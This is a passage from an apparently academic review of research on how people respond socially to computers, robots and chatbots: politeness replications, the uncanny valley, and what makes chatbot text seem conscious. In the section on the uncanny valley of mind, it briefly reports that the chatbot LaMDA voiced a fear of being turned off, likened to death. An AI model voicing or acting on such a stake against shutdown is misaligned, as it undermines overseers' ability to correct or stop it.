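Reeves and Nass claimed that all people respond socially to media, whatever their age or knowledge. If so, the politeness experiment should still produce the same result. Heyselaar repeated it in 2022 with 132 people recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts and content. Seventy-four evaluated the computer on that same computer, and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

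Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The standardised difference between them (Cohen's *d*) was -0.03, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium-sized effect. People who answered on the same computer agreed with one another no more than the others did.

With a sample of this size, the margin of error on *d* is roughly ±0.35, so the replication rules out anything close to the original effect, although a small one could still exist. The original study compared groups of only ten, and statistically significant results from samples that small tend to exaggerate the true effect, so students in the 1990s may have been less polite to computers than the original result suggests.

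Heyselaar thinks instead that the effect was real and has disappeared, because people respond socially only to new technology. In the early 1990s, even experienced users mostly used computers for word processing and e-mail, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new to them. Heyselaar also cites research in which people's reactions faded with use. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from traditional teaching, but this advantage shrank after three weeks. Adults who chatted with a "friend" chatbot over three weeks rated it less likable and less believable each time.

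This explanation is hard to test because it is unclear when a technology stops being new. Heyselaar counts text chatbots in 2003 and robots in 2021 as no longer novel because experiments with them found no CASA effect. Yet few people had much experience of robots in 2021. None of the 32 people whom Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) recruited that year for *One size fits all?* had ever interacted with a social robot. More experience also does not reliably weaken social responses. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, describe a study in which people with more computer experience reacted more positively to a computer's flattery.

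Heyselaar also raises a possibility under which the result would not count against CASA. People now expect devices to share data, so the participants may have assumed that ratings they entered on the second computer would reach the first, and been polite on both. The scores fit this idea, since 5.7 is close to the 5.6 that the polite students gave in the original study and well above the 4.5 that the others gave. But the two samples came from different countries and generations, so comparing their raw scores is unreliable. Ratings on paper might have helped to settle the matter, but Heyselaar left that condition out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

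Heyselaar notes that the replication was also limited because the original model of computer was not available and politeness is only one of the behaviours that CASA covers. The failed replication is strong evidence against the claim that everyone is automatically polite to any computer that uses social language. It is weaker evidence about flattery, stereotypes or teamwork, or about machines with faces and voices.

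### Robots and chatbots

In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) used robots in a conceptual replication of the politeness study by Nass and colleagues. Their data did not support their hypotheses, even though a robot has a body and often a face, and so might seem more likely than a desktop computer to make people polite. The result is a problem for the original theory, and also for the novelty explanation, because robots were still unfamiliar to most people in 2020.

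Nientimp and colleagues studied a different kind of consideration, leaving a partner a choice. In their task, a person chooses one of three objects, such as two blue pens and one black pen, knowing that a partner will choose next. Taking a blue pen is the considerate choice because it leaves the partner both colours to pick from. The 32 participants did the task before and after keeping Cozmo, a small robot that speaks and displays emotions, at home for three days. They had to spend at least 20 minutes a day with it.

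Participants were no more considerate when Cozmo would choose next than when nobody would, on either the first day or the third. Over the same period, they came to see Cozmo as significantly more human-like. This suggests that their impression of the robot and their behaviour towards it are poor guides to each other. The questionnaire used pairs such as "fake" and "natural", so it measured human-likeness and did not directly measure attributed mind.

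People may also have ignored Cozmo's interests because a robot has little use for a pen. Nientimp and colleagues asked another group to rate how useful the original objects were, and the average was 5.76 out of 10 for humans and 1.30 for robots. They then ran the task online with 200 people, using objects that people considered about equally useful to both, such as USB keys and voltmeters. Some participants read a neutral description of their human or robot partner, and others read one that emphasised the partner's emotions and intentions.

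This time people did seem to be considerate, and the difference between human and robot partners was not statistically significant. Describing the robot's emotions and intentions made almost no difference. Considerate choices rose by 7% for the robot described this way and by 6.8% for the neutral robot. For the equivalent human partners, they rose by 11.3% and 2.6%.

Nientimp and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against CASA, since people did not treat robots in the same way as humans. The second experiment can also support a version of Nass and Moon's view, because people were about as considerate to a robot whether or not they had read about its feelings. However, chance could have produced some of this apparent consideration. The researchers compared choices among three objects, two of them the same colour, with choices among four, two of each colour. Someone who picks at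 random will take one of the matching pair two-thirds of the time in the first case, but will pick that colour only half the time in the second.

Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, argue that CASA applies to chatbots, which converse far better than the computers of the 1990s. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student named Hannah asks whether the cafeteria is still open. The chatbot says yes, but she finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." In the other version, the cafeteria is open and she means it.

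The chatbot cannot know what Hannah found. But when events like the locked doors made a remark sarcastic, participants judged 36% of the time that the chatbot would take it as sarcasm, compared with 1% when the remark was sincere. People make a similar mistake about human listeners when they forget that the listener doesn't have the same information they do. Petrasch and Jucks conclude that interaction with chatbots is fundamentally social, and suggest that people would not make the mistake about an inanimate object.

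The study had no human listener or simple device for comparison, so it cannot show whether chatbots get special treatment. It also measured what people expected a chatbot to understand, which is a judgement about its abilities, not a social behaviour towards it. Even that expectation was limited, since participants chose a reply that fitted the sarcasm only 18% of the time when asked to pick what the chatbot would say next.

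### The machine or its programmer

Someone who is polite to a computer might be thinking of the person who programmed it. That would explain the behaviour without assuming that people act mindlessly or attribute a mind to the machine. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving everyone the same interaction with a computer but telling some people that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers.

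The two groups responded differently, although the instructions should have made no difference if people normally have the programmer in mind. Responses also differed in a second study, where the alternative to the computer was an imagined person elsewhere on a network. Sundar and Nass conclude that people respond to the computer itself as the source of what it communicates.

This is good evidence that thinking about a programmer isn't the same as thinking about a computer, but weaker evidence about what people do when nobody tells them what to think, because the instruction "you are dealing with a computer" may have stopped some people from thinking about the programmer. A person can also treat a computer as the source of a message without believing that it thinks or feels, much as people do with a thermometer.

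### Habits learned from machines

People have used computers for decades and may have developed habits specifically for them. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) keep the idea that people respond mindlessly but question whether the scripts people follow always come from dealing with humans. Someone who talks to a voice assistant every day learns to give short commands, repeat them when they fail, and skip the small talk. In time these habits become as automatic as the ones used with people.

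Gambino and colleagues point out that people have much more contact with computers than they used to. Fewer than 40% of US households owned one in 1997, compared with more than 80% in 2016. They also cite studies in which people's responses to machines changed with repeated contact. Children responded less socially to robots over time, while users of a smartphone assistant developed a sense of partnership with it over two months.

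This could explain Heyselaar's result without assuming that people have stopped responding automatically. Students who have filled in hundreds of online forms have a routine for rating things on a screen, and it doesn't include being polite to the computer. But the theory can fit almost any outcome, because researchers can attribute politeness to a human script and its absence to a machine script. Gambino and colleagues accept that researchers still need to identify the machine scripts. They recommend long-term studies and exploratory methods, such as analysing open-ended answers.

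If people do have scripts for machines, a human-like design could lead researchers to infer too much or too little attribution of mind from users' behaviour. A user might thank a robot out of a habit learned from people, or ignore its greeting out of a habit learned from phone menus, and neither response would show how much mind the user attributes to it.

### Which cues produce a social response

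CASA's founders wrote that a machine needs "enough cues" to produce a social response, but never said how many are enough. Lombard and Xu try to answer this by ranking cues as primary or secondary. The primary cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape. They propose that any one of these is sufficient, but not necessary, to make a machine seem like a social being. Secondary cues, such as size, language, motion and a machine-sounding voice, have weaker effects that depend more on the circumstances.

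Some evidence supports treating cues differently. Lombard and Xu cite an early experiment by Nass and Steuer in which changing the voice affected people's judgements more than changing the box it came from. But Gambino and colleagues deny that a single human-like feature is always enough. They say a stapler with googly eyes, for example, isn't a social actor because it shows no potential to communicate on its own account. The eyes might still make someone smile, so the disagreement depends partly on what counts as a social response.

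The politeness experiment is also hard to fit into the ranking, since the first computer had none of the primary cues and used only text. Lombard and Xu could reply that it was interactive, which they think should be enough by itself. If so, a plain chatbot may already have most of what makes people polite to it, and adding a face would affect their manners less than designers might expect.

Lombard and Xu also try to reconcile mindlessness with anthropomorphism. They distinguish mindless anthropomorphism, which is quick and spontaneous, from mindful anthropomorphism, in which someone deliberately gives a thing human characteristics. They expect the mindless kind to be more important when a machine has many strong cues, as a lifelike android does, and the mindful kind when cues are sparse, as when a driver names a favourite car.

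This is plausible for androids and cars, but it makes the wrong prediction about the original computer. The computer had very sparse cues, so Lombard and Xu's theory suggests that the students deliberately treated it as human-like. Nass and Moon's main argument was that people did not do this deliberately and denied it when asked. Lombard and Xu allow for exceptions, because people and situations differ, but the experiment that made CASA famous would have to be one of them.

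### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2023) propose in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that people treat a robot much as they treat a puppet. A child who talks to Kermit the Frog knows that Kermit is made of cloth, but goes along with the pretence that a frog is talking. Similar pretence may explain social behaviour towards robots without assuming either mindless habit or a belief that the robot has a mind.

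Clark and Fischer distinguish three things that people can pay attention to in a robot: the raw object, made of metal, plastic and motors; the depiction, which consists of the features that people are supposed to interpret, such as a painted smile; and the character that people imagine from the depiction. People can switch quickly between these. If a robot stops moving, they can wonder whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died.

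Their main example is a conversation between three Danish adults and Smooth, a wheeled robot that serves drinks and speaks English. When Smooth says "Cheers!", a woman they call Beth raises her glass and says "Cheers" back, although the robot has no arms and cannot drink. A moment later she talks to her friends about the robot in Danish, which would be rude in front of a human waiter. One friend looks behind the robot to see what it is carrying, and the other stands back and watches.

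CASA does not easily explain this scene. If social responses are automatic, all three people should have responded to the greeting, and Beth should not have dropped her manners so suddenly. Clark and Fischer can explain the scene as a pretence that Beth joined briefly and her friends never joined. Beth also laughed. Lombard and Xu mention an earlier study in which people laughed at a robot's greeting, and they take the laughter as a sign that the response was not entirely mindless.

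People may also be pretending when they describe a robot's mind. Someone who says that a robot is sad may mean it the way a theatre-goer means that Hamlet is sad. Neither has to believe that the robot or the actor feels anything.

Eng, Yam and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, object that this describes how people think about robots from a distance, not how they act when they meet one. They argue that people interact with something that moves and talks in front of them as an authentic agent with a mind. A spectator can enjoy a play without being drawn into it, but a robot that approaches someone and asks a question requires a response. If Eng and colleagues are right, social behaviour is a sign that people attribute a mind to the robot, which contradicts both Nass and Moon and Clark and Fischer.

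The scene with Smooth counts against the strongest version of this objection, because all three adults faced a moving, talking robot and two of them did not play along. It is less clear whether Beth was pretending, following a habit, or briefly feeling that someone had toasted her. Asking her might not settle it, since Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may be unable to report accurately how they interpret a robot. The same warning applies to the students who denied that computers warranted politeness, and Nass and Moon's case depends heavily on believing those denials.

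## Whether the uncanny valley comes from seeing a mind in a machine

Social habit explains why people thank a robot more easily than it explains why a lifelike robot makes them uneasy. The unease might therefore be a sign that people see a mind in the robot, even if they would deny it when asked. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that human-like robots are unnerving because their appearance leads people to see in them a capacity to feel.

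This proposal is often part of a longer argument that a human-like appearance makes people attribute experience to a machine, that attributed experience makes the machine eerie, and that eeriness makes people less willing to accept it. If all three claims were true, unease would limit how much feeling people attributed to machines in practice, because the designs that most encouraged such attributions would put people off. But each claim could be true without the others. A face might make a robot seem able to feel and also look slightly wrong, with only the wrongness causing unease. And people may keep using a robot they find creepy if it does its job well.

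### Gray and Wegner's three experiments

Gray and Wegner start from the premise that people commonly assume machines can plan and act but cannot feel. A face with human-like eyes suggests feeling, which conflicts with that assumption. Conflicts with deep-rooted expectations make people uneasy in many other situations, so Gray and Wegner predicted that unease would be linked to attributing experience (the capacity to feel) to a machine, but not to attributing agency (the capacity to plan and act).

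In the first test of this idea, 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, each watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw its face, while others saw it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts visible. They then rated from 1 to 5 how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, and how much they thought the robot could feel pain and fear (experience) or plan and control itself (agency).

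People who saw the face reported more unease (1.77 against 1.32) and attributed more experience to the robot (1.71 against 1.30). Attributed agency hardly differed, at 1.87 with the face and 2.00 without it. When Gray and Wegner used both kinds of attribution to predict unease, experience had a standardised coefficient of 0.42, while the coefficient for agency was close to zero. They also used a Sobel test to check whether appearance affected unease through attributed experience, and this indirect effect was significant (Z = 2.28).

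This mediation test cannot establish that attributing experience to the robot caused the unease, because the researchers measured both in the same people and controlled neither. A strange face might unsettle people first and then make them wonder what the robot feels. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching. The experiment used only two views of one robot, so it could not test for a valley, which would require at least a less human-like figure, a nearly human one and a real person.

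Gray and Wegner acknowledged the problem with correlation, and their next two experiments changed the supposed cause directly. In the first, 45 people read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer" with no human-like appearance. In one version it was like a normal computer but more powerful, in another it could plan ahead and control itself, and in a third it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. In the last experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was quite normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The table shows how uneasy each description made people, on a scale from 1 to 5.

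| Subject | Ordinary version | Version with agency changed | Version with experience changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | 1.22 | 1.36 (agency added) | 3.27 (experience added) |
| Man | 1.88 | 1.98 (agency removed) | 2.88 (experience removed) |

In both experiments, changing experience, but not agency, made people significantly more uneasy. Gray and Wegner write that "we are happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things", and conclude that people regard feeling as fundamental to humans and absent from machines.

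The supercomputer experiment is good evidence that the idea of a feeling machine disturbs people. It is weaker evidence that this idea explains the unease caused by Kaspar's face, because the computer's description raised attributed experience far more than the face did. The description raised the computer's experience rating by 3.5 points and unease by about 2 points, or roughly 0.6 points of unease per point of experience. Seeing Kaspar's face raised attributed experience by only 0.41 points. At the same rate, unease would have risen by about 0.24 points, but it rose by 0.45. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the relationship between experience ratings and unease is a straight line and is the same for a robot and a computer. Still, it suggests that something else about the face was also unsettling.

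Another difficulty comes from a small additional survey, in which Gray and Wegner asked 28 online workers how well words for agency and experience describe typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored higher on both, by about the same margin. If people think computers lack planning as much as they lack feeling, a computer that plans should be about as unnerving as one that feels. Gray and Wegner answer that people are already used to machines with some agency, and that explicit ratings don't capture a deeper, emotional expectation about feeling. That may be right, but the main evidence for this expectation in these experiments is the unease it is supposed to explain.

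### Reacting to a description or to an appearance

Karl MacDorman of Indiana University objects that describing a machine as sentient does not test how people react to its appearance. Mori's graph is about figures that people see or touch. Someone who reads that a computer can feel hunger is reacting to an idea, and could be uneasy for reasons unrelated to faces, such as worry about what a frightened supercomputer might do. Gray and Wegner would probably reply that they left out the face deliberately, to show that the uncanny valley is one case of a more general reaction to minds where people think they don't belong. The dispute is then about whether unease at a machine's appearance has the same cause as unease at the idea that it has a mind.

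MacDorman (2024) re-analysed ten experiments to compare the effects of appearance and attributed experience. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) summarises a meta-regression in which physical appearance often affected eeriness more than attributed experience did, and written descriptions of experience had a negligible effect once people could also see the machine. This is a serious problem for Gray and Wegner's theory as an account of robots, because if attributed feeling makes a robot's face eerie, telling people that the robot can feel should make the same face eerier.

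MacDorman also ran an experiment that shifted people's beliefs about machine sentience. Those who ascribed more sentience to robots did not find them eerier. This is a more direct test than the Kaspar study because it changed people's beliefs about machines instead of only measuring them. But the result may still be compatible with Gray and Wegner's theory, which holds that a feeling robot is eerie because people assume machines cannot feel. Persuading people that machines might be sentient could make them attribute more feeling to robots but also weaken the assumption that made a feeling robot disturbing, and the two changes could cancel out.

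Jang and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which humanoid robots seemed less uncanny when they were presented as lacking feelings. People attributed less feeling to these robots, which statistically explained the drop in uncanniness. Researchers have therefore both raised and lowered people's belief that robots have feelings, but eeriness changed accordingly only when they lowered it.

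Virtual reality lets researchers change a character's appearance separately from who or what supposedly controls it. *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (Ratajczyk, 2025) describes an experiment in which people met a character that looked like either a robot or a human and was supposedly controlled by either an AI or another person. People found the robot-like character eerier. The supposed controller did not reliably change eeriness by itself, but appearance and supposed controller together affected how likable people found the character and how physically aroused they became, as judged from their heart rate and skin conductance.

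This result supports MacDorman's view that appearance matters most. But it is not a clean test of attributed experience, because people who think an AI controls a character may not think the AI feels anything.

Another of Ratajczyk's experiments fits Gray and Wegner's theory better. People met four characters in a virtual café, either in virtual reality or on an ordinary screen, and found a moderately human-like character the eeriest. The more strongly they believed that humans are unique, the eerier they found it. We would expect this if eeriness came from a conflict between what a figure suggests and what people think a machine can be. But believing that humans are unique could also make people dislike imitations of humans even if they see no feeling in them.

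### A mind seen and then withdrawn

Attributed mind might matter in the opposite way. In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020) point out that people attribute minds to pets, cartoon characters and plainly mechanical robots without finding them eerie. Gray and Wegner can explain why pets aren't eerie, because people expect animals to feel, but it is less clear how they would explain a friendly mechanical robot.

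Wang and colleagues propose that people first attribute a mind to an android and then stop doing so, which they call the dehumanization hypothesis. People can detect a face within about a tenth of a second, and they tend to assume that a face has a mind behind it. From about 400 milliseconds, they begin to distinguish living faces from artificial ones. A human face continues to seem alive, while a mechanical face never does. An android's face seems alive only at first, much as Mori's prosthetic hand seems real until someone shakes it.

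To test this, Wang and colleagues showed 58 students photographs of 19 humans, 25 androids and 13 mechanical-looking robots. The students saw all the faces for 100 milliseconds each, then all of them again for 500, and then for 1,000. Each time, they rated how alive the face looked on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Type of face | Rating at 100 ms | Rating at 500 ms | Rating at 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
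| Human | 5.07 | 4.90 | 4.93 |
| Android | 3.14 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| Mechanical | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Only the ratings of androids fell significantly, almost entirely between 100 and 500 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues argue that Gray and Wegner's theory predicts the opposite, because people who first saw a machine would attribute more mind to it as they kept looking. But Gray and Wegner made no prediction about fractions of a second, and their theory could allow people to get the impression almost at once that an android can feel.

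The first study did not measure eeriness, so Wang and colleagues ran two more with 22 students each. They compared android faces that stayed intact with android faces that were intact for 100 milliseconds before a filter removed either their fine detail or their coarse shapes. They expected the filter to disrupt the check that makes an android stop looking alive. With the filter, ratings of how alive the faces looked no longer fell with longer exposure, and the faces were rated less uncanny. On a six-point scale, uncanniness dropped from 4.39 to 3.99 when only fine detail remained, and from 4.07 to 3.83 when only coarse shapes remained. The filter had no significant effect on the uncanniness of human or mechanical faces, which counts against the idea that blurring any picture makes it less eerie.

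One problem with these results is that the students saw the same faces repeatedly, always with the short exposures first. The 100-millisecond display was the same intact photograph in both conditions, so its ratings should have been about equal. In the study that kept fine detail, they were 3.46 in the control condition and 2.69 in the filtered one. The most likely explanation is that the students had already rated the faces in the control condition and remembered which ones were artificial. The 0.77 gap between the conditions is almost as large as the 0.81 fall from the shortest to the longest exposure in the control condition. Familiarity could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of longer exposure, and perhaps some of the drop in uncanniness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure may have distorted the uncanniness ratings. Showing each face to each person only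 once would avoid the problem.

"Alive" also doesn't mean "able to feel". At a glance, a photograph of an android can pass for one of a person, and the ratings may fall just because people notice their mistake. Wang and colleagues also say it is unclear why it should be eerie to stop attributing a mind to something. They suggest that doing so might trigger an evolved form of disgust that leads people to avoid others.

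Gray and Wegner's own experiment with the unfeeling man may offer a simpler answer. People found him more unnerving than an ordinary man because they expect humans to feel. If people initially take an android for a human, its apparent lack of feeling should disturb them for the same reason. Both theories would then explain eeriness by a broken expectation about feeling, and would differ on whether people first take the android for a machine or a person. That may depend on the situation, since people expect a machine in a robotics laboratory but a person when they glance at a receptionist.

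### Robots that seem to have less mind

In *Now you feel it, now you don't*, Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis (2016) looked at whether eeriness rises with attributed mind when a robot's appearance hardly changes. They showed 155 people online 40 pictures of the same type of robot with a person, in situations such as giving directions, hugging or giving money to a beggar. The robot seemed eerier when people thought it less intelligent and less capable of emotion, which is the reverse of what Gray and Wegner's theory suggests. But perceived capacity for emotion no longer predicted eeriness once the researchers controlled for how animate and human-like the robot seemed.

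In a second study, 106 people in a laboratory rated 20 of these pictures and 20 matching ones with a human in the robot's place. Humans seemed eerier when they appeared less capable of emotion, less intelligent or less considerate. For robots, the best predictor of eeriness was how useless the robot seemed, and apparent capacity for emotion was unrelated to it. Quadflieg and colleagues note that Broadbent's study of the blood pressure robot also found no link between capacity for emotion and eeriness.

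The two studies measured eeriness differently, which affects how much weight to give the first result. The online scale ran from "reassuring" to "eerie", so a robot could score towards the eerie end just by not being reassuring. The laboratory study used a separate eeriness scale and told people what the word meant, and the link with emotion disappeared. The safest conclusion is that robots did not become eerier as they seemed more capable of emotion. The stronger claim that seeing less emotion makes a robot eerie has much less support.

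Even this evidence may not be conclusive, because research cited in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) suggests that people may deny robots a mind to cope with the uncanniness they feel. If so, a robot might unsettle people by seeming to feel, and they might then rate it low on feeling because it unsettled them. Researchers who only correlate ratings of uncanniness and feeling could miss the original effect or even find the reverse. Quadflieg and colleagues' data cannot rule this out, but the direction of the effect is also uncertain in Gray and Wegner's result with Kaspar.

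### How large the valley is

In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) combined 247 results from 72 studies of the uncanny valley, the unease that nearly human figures can cause, and found a large effect. Reactions to more and less uncanny figures differed by about one standard deviation on average (Hedges' *g* = 1.01).

That figure is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that researchers or journals left weak results unpublished. When Diel and colleagues removed the 66 least precise results, the average effect fell to 0.68. A further test for selective reporting still indicated a real effect.

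The average also combines two comparisons. People reacted much worse to nearly human figures than to fully human ones (*g* = 1.34), but the difference between nearly human and less human-like figures was about half as large (0.64). The second comparison is the relevant one for a company choosing between a cartoonish robot and an android. Many of the studies also used distorted faces or blends of two pictures, which may look wrong in ways that an actual robot would not.

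Mara and colleagues combined 49 studies, with 3,556 participants, that used only real robots or photographs and videos of them. Liking rose with human-likeness until about three-quarters of the way up the scale, then levelled off but did not fall. However, hardly any robots averaged above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, and a third of the 131 ratings were of one robot model, NAO, so the missing drop is weak evidence against Mori. The data also count against Mori's idea that movement exaggerates the curve, although only 19 of the ratings were of robots that stayed still.

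The two meta-analyses also measured different reactions. Mara and colleagues used likability, and Diel and colleagues argue that warmth towards a figure is a poor measure of whether it is uncanny. Their example is the conductor in the 2004 film *The Polar Express*, whom viewers might like as a character while finding the computer animation creepy. Quadflieg and colleagues' results support this distinction. Their robot was more likable when it seemed more capable of emotion, but no eerier.

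Some evidence about real robots does cover very human-like ones. *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017) reports a clear and consistent valley in 72 people's responses to pictures of 60 robots and humans. Ratajczyk's analysis of more than 220,000 YouTube comments found that people used words such as "scary" and "creepy" more often for very human-like robots. Only the human-likeness of the robots' faces produced a valley-shaped pattern, which suggests that something specific to faces is involved.

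Evidence from animals makes it harder to explain the whole effect by saying that people attribute feelings to what they see. Diel and colleagues found a very large effect (*g* = 1.94) in four studies that used nonhuman animals as stimuli. People already think that cats feel, so a distorted cat should not surprise them by seeming to feel. Gray and Wegner themselves mention evidence that monkeys react to nearly realistic monkey faces, and they accept that attributing a mind is not always the cause.

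Perceptual theories explain these cases more easily. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared predictions from nine types of theory with 136 people's reactions to ten kinds of stimuli. They found support for an explanation based on configural processing, the perception of how features are arranged as a whole. People are very sensitive to small errors in a familiar arrangement such as a face. On this account, an android is eerie because its face is slightly wrong, whether or not anyone thinks it can feel.

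Seeing a mind in a machine could still add to the uncanny effect in some cases. Schein and Gray argue that abnormal eyes are uncanny because they disrupt how people perceive a mind. But eyes are a difficult test case, because they are a cue to what someone feels and also the part of a face where an error may be most obvious. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change what people think the eyes reveal without changing how the eyes look.

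### The uncanny valley of mind

Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot might be unnerving if it conveyed emotions, even without a human-like appearance. Other researchers have since used the phrase "uncanny valley of mind" for unease at machines that seem to have advanced mental abilities, especially emotional ones. Jang and colleagues give the example of LaMDA, a chatbot that a Google engineer called sentient in 2022. LaMDA had produced statements about a fear of being turned off, which the statements compared to death. The public reacted with fascination and unease.

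Experiments with written descriptions generally support the idea. Jang and colleagues report that robots seemed eerier to people when described as able to feel than when described as able to plan and act, and least eerie when described only as tools. Gray and Wegner, by contrast, found that agency, the ability to plan and act, had no significant effect on unease at their supercomputer. Agency may be more worrying in a robot that can move around, or Gray and Wegner's experiment, with about 15 people per group, may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

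Jang and colleagues also describe an experiment with virtual characters that displayed empathy. People found the characters eerier when they thought an autonomous AI, rather than a human, controlled them, although the characters seemed equally human-like and attractive in both cases. This shows that beliefs can affect eeriness even when appearance stays the same, which is hard to explain by badly proportioned faces. The result conflicts with Ratajczyk's finding that the supposed mind made no reliable difference by itself. The characters' empathy may explain the conflict, since a machine that responds to feelings gives people more reason to think about what produces the response than one that only looks human.

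Findings based on descriptions of machines may not carry over to conversations, because people may not believe a machine that says it feels something. Jang and colleagues had 193 university students talk briefly with a scripted AI counsellor that looked either machine-like or human-like. The counsellor disclosed nothing about its own experiences, disclosed a little, or expressed deep emotions. Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little, and less close when it went deeper. Their evaluations of the human-like counsellor generally improved as its disclosures became deeper.

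The results for the machine-like counsellor resemble an uncanny valley, but they do not seem to come from students attributing too much feeling to it. Students saw the counsellor as less human-like when it disclosed deep emotion than when it disclosed only a little, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the loss of intimacy. They may have found emotional statements unconvincing from something that looked like a machine. The six outcome measures did not include eeriness, so the experiment cannot show whether the counsellor also unsettled them.

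According to Jang and colleagues' summary of the meta-regression, attributed experience remains important for AI without a body and is likely to become more influential as AI advances. Gray and Wegner's explanation may therefore still hold for machines without a face, the case where they tested it most directly. A chatbot has no eyes or skin to look wrong, so any unease may come mainly from people's ideas about what is behind its words.

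### Whether eeriness keeps people away

Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis contains some evidence that people avoid uncanny figures. Avoidance and the time people spent looking at a figure were among the indirect measures with the largest effects. Participants in *Understanding the Uncanny* also showed aversion in both their behaviour and their ratings. But people can look away from a picture without giving anything up, whereas refusing a hospital robot's help may mean waiting for a nurse. People who dislike the robot's face may still prefer its help to waiting.

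*Mind reading machines* reports that people accept machines with experience less readily than machines with agency, and often find them eerier. Both reactions could have a common cause, such as worry that a machine with emotions would be unpredictable or would need moral consideration. To show that eeriness itself reduces acceptance, researchers would have to change how eerie a machine is without changing what people think it can do or feel.

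Acceptance of a robot might also affect how eerie it seems. Quadflieg and colleagues found that robots seemed eerier when they seemed less useful, and they cite research in which a robot that could supposedly feel seemed less eerie as a social worker than as a data analyst. People may be more comfortable with an emotional machine when its emotions have an obvious purpose. Quadflieg and colleagues also found less eeriness among people more familiar with robots, so an early reaction may be a poor guide to whether someone will use a robot for years.

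Only the first of the original argument's three claims largely holds up. A human-like face can lead people to attribute more experience to a machine, even if it doesn't affect their unease. The second claim, that attributed experience causes eeriness, is best supported for machines that people only read about. It may also apply to chatbots, but it doesn't explain most reactions to nearly human faces. The third claim, that eeriness reduces acceptance, is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from brief reactions to pictures and descriptions. Unease is therefore an unreliable sign that someone is attributing too much feeling to a robot, and designers can't count on it to stop people from doing so.

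## The case that speech and behaviour matter more than appearance

In 2022, the engineer Blake Lemoine called Google's chatbot LaMDA sentient, though it had no face or body. He formed his view from conversations with it and sought a lawyer to represent its interests. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the transcripts he released include statements by LaMDA that it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times. Few if any experts agreed with him, but LaMDA's appearance had nothing to do with his belief.

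Some researchers think that what a machine says and does generally affects how much mind people attribute to it more than how it looks. If they are right, most of the experiments on eyes and faces have studied the weaker cause, and a chatbot in a plain text window could seem to have more of a mind than a humanoid robot that says little. Researchers can fairly easily show that words alone can lead people to attribute a mind, but showing that words or actions matter more than looks is harder because it requires an experiment that varies both.

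### What people attribute to a chatbot's text

In an early survey, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 2024), 67% of respondents thought it possible that ChatGPT was conscious. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as evidence that this is not a fringe opinion.

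Thinking something possible is a low bar, though. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which most users attributed at least some consciousness to the language model GPT-3, but also to a robot vacuum cleaner. In response to a more demanding question in a representative survey published in 2025, which Comșa also cites, about 20% of US adults said that sentient AI already exists. The two surveys used different questions, so the drop from 67% to 20% does not mean that people have become more sceptical.

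Kang and colleagues wanted to know which features of a chatbot's text make the chatbot seem conscious. They held 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, and selected 99 passages. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, such as fluency, empathy and knowledge. Then 123 adults in South Korea, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated from 1 to 5 how conscious the AI seemed in each one. The researchers ran a separate regression for each participant to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered that person's ratings when the other seven stayed the same.

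The eight features together predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 participants better than chance. Among those 82, the AI seemed more conscious mainly when it reflected on its own inner states (significant for 39 people) or expressed its own emotions (significant for 35). Displaying knowledge was the main thing that made it seem less conscious (significant for 39). Empathy made little difference. A chatbot that writes "I feel uneasy about this" would therefore tend to seem more conscious than one that writes "You must feel uneasy about this".

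Participants also responded differently to the same cue. Kang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups, and fluent language made the AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another. A developer who removed one cue might therefore make the AI seem less conscious to some users and more conscious to others.

These figures show how many people each feature influenced, not how strongly, and no feature was significant for even half of the 82 participants. Kang and colleagues also compared existing passages instead of changing one feature at a time, so passages about the AI's feelings may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants read a short explanation of subjective consciousness before they started, and a passage in which an AI describes its inner states fits that explanation better than a passage of facts does. Some participants may therefore have rated how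 well the text described consciousness, not how likely the AI was to have it.

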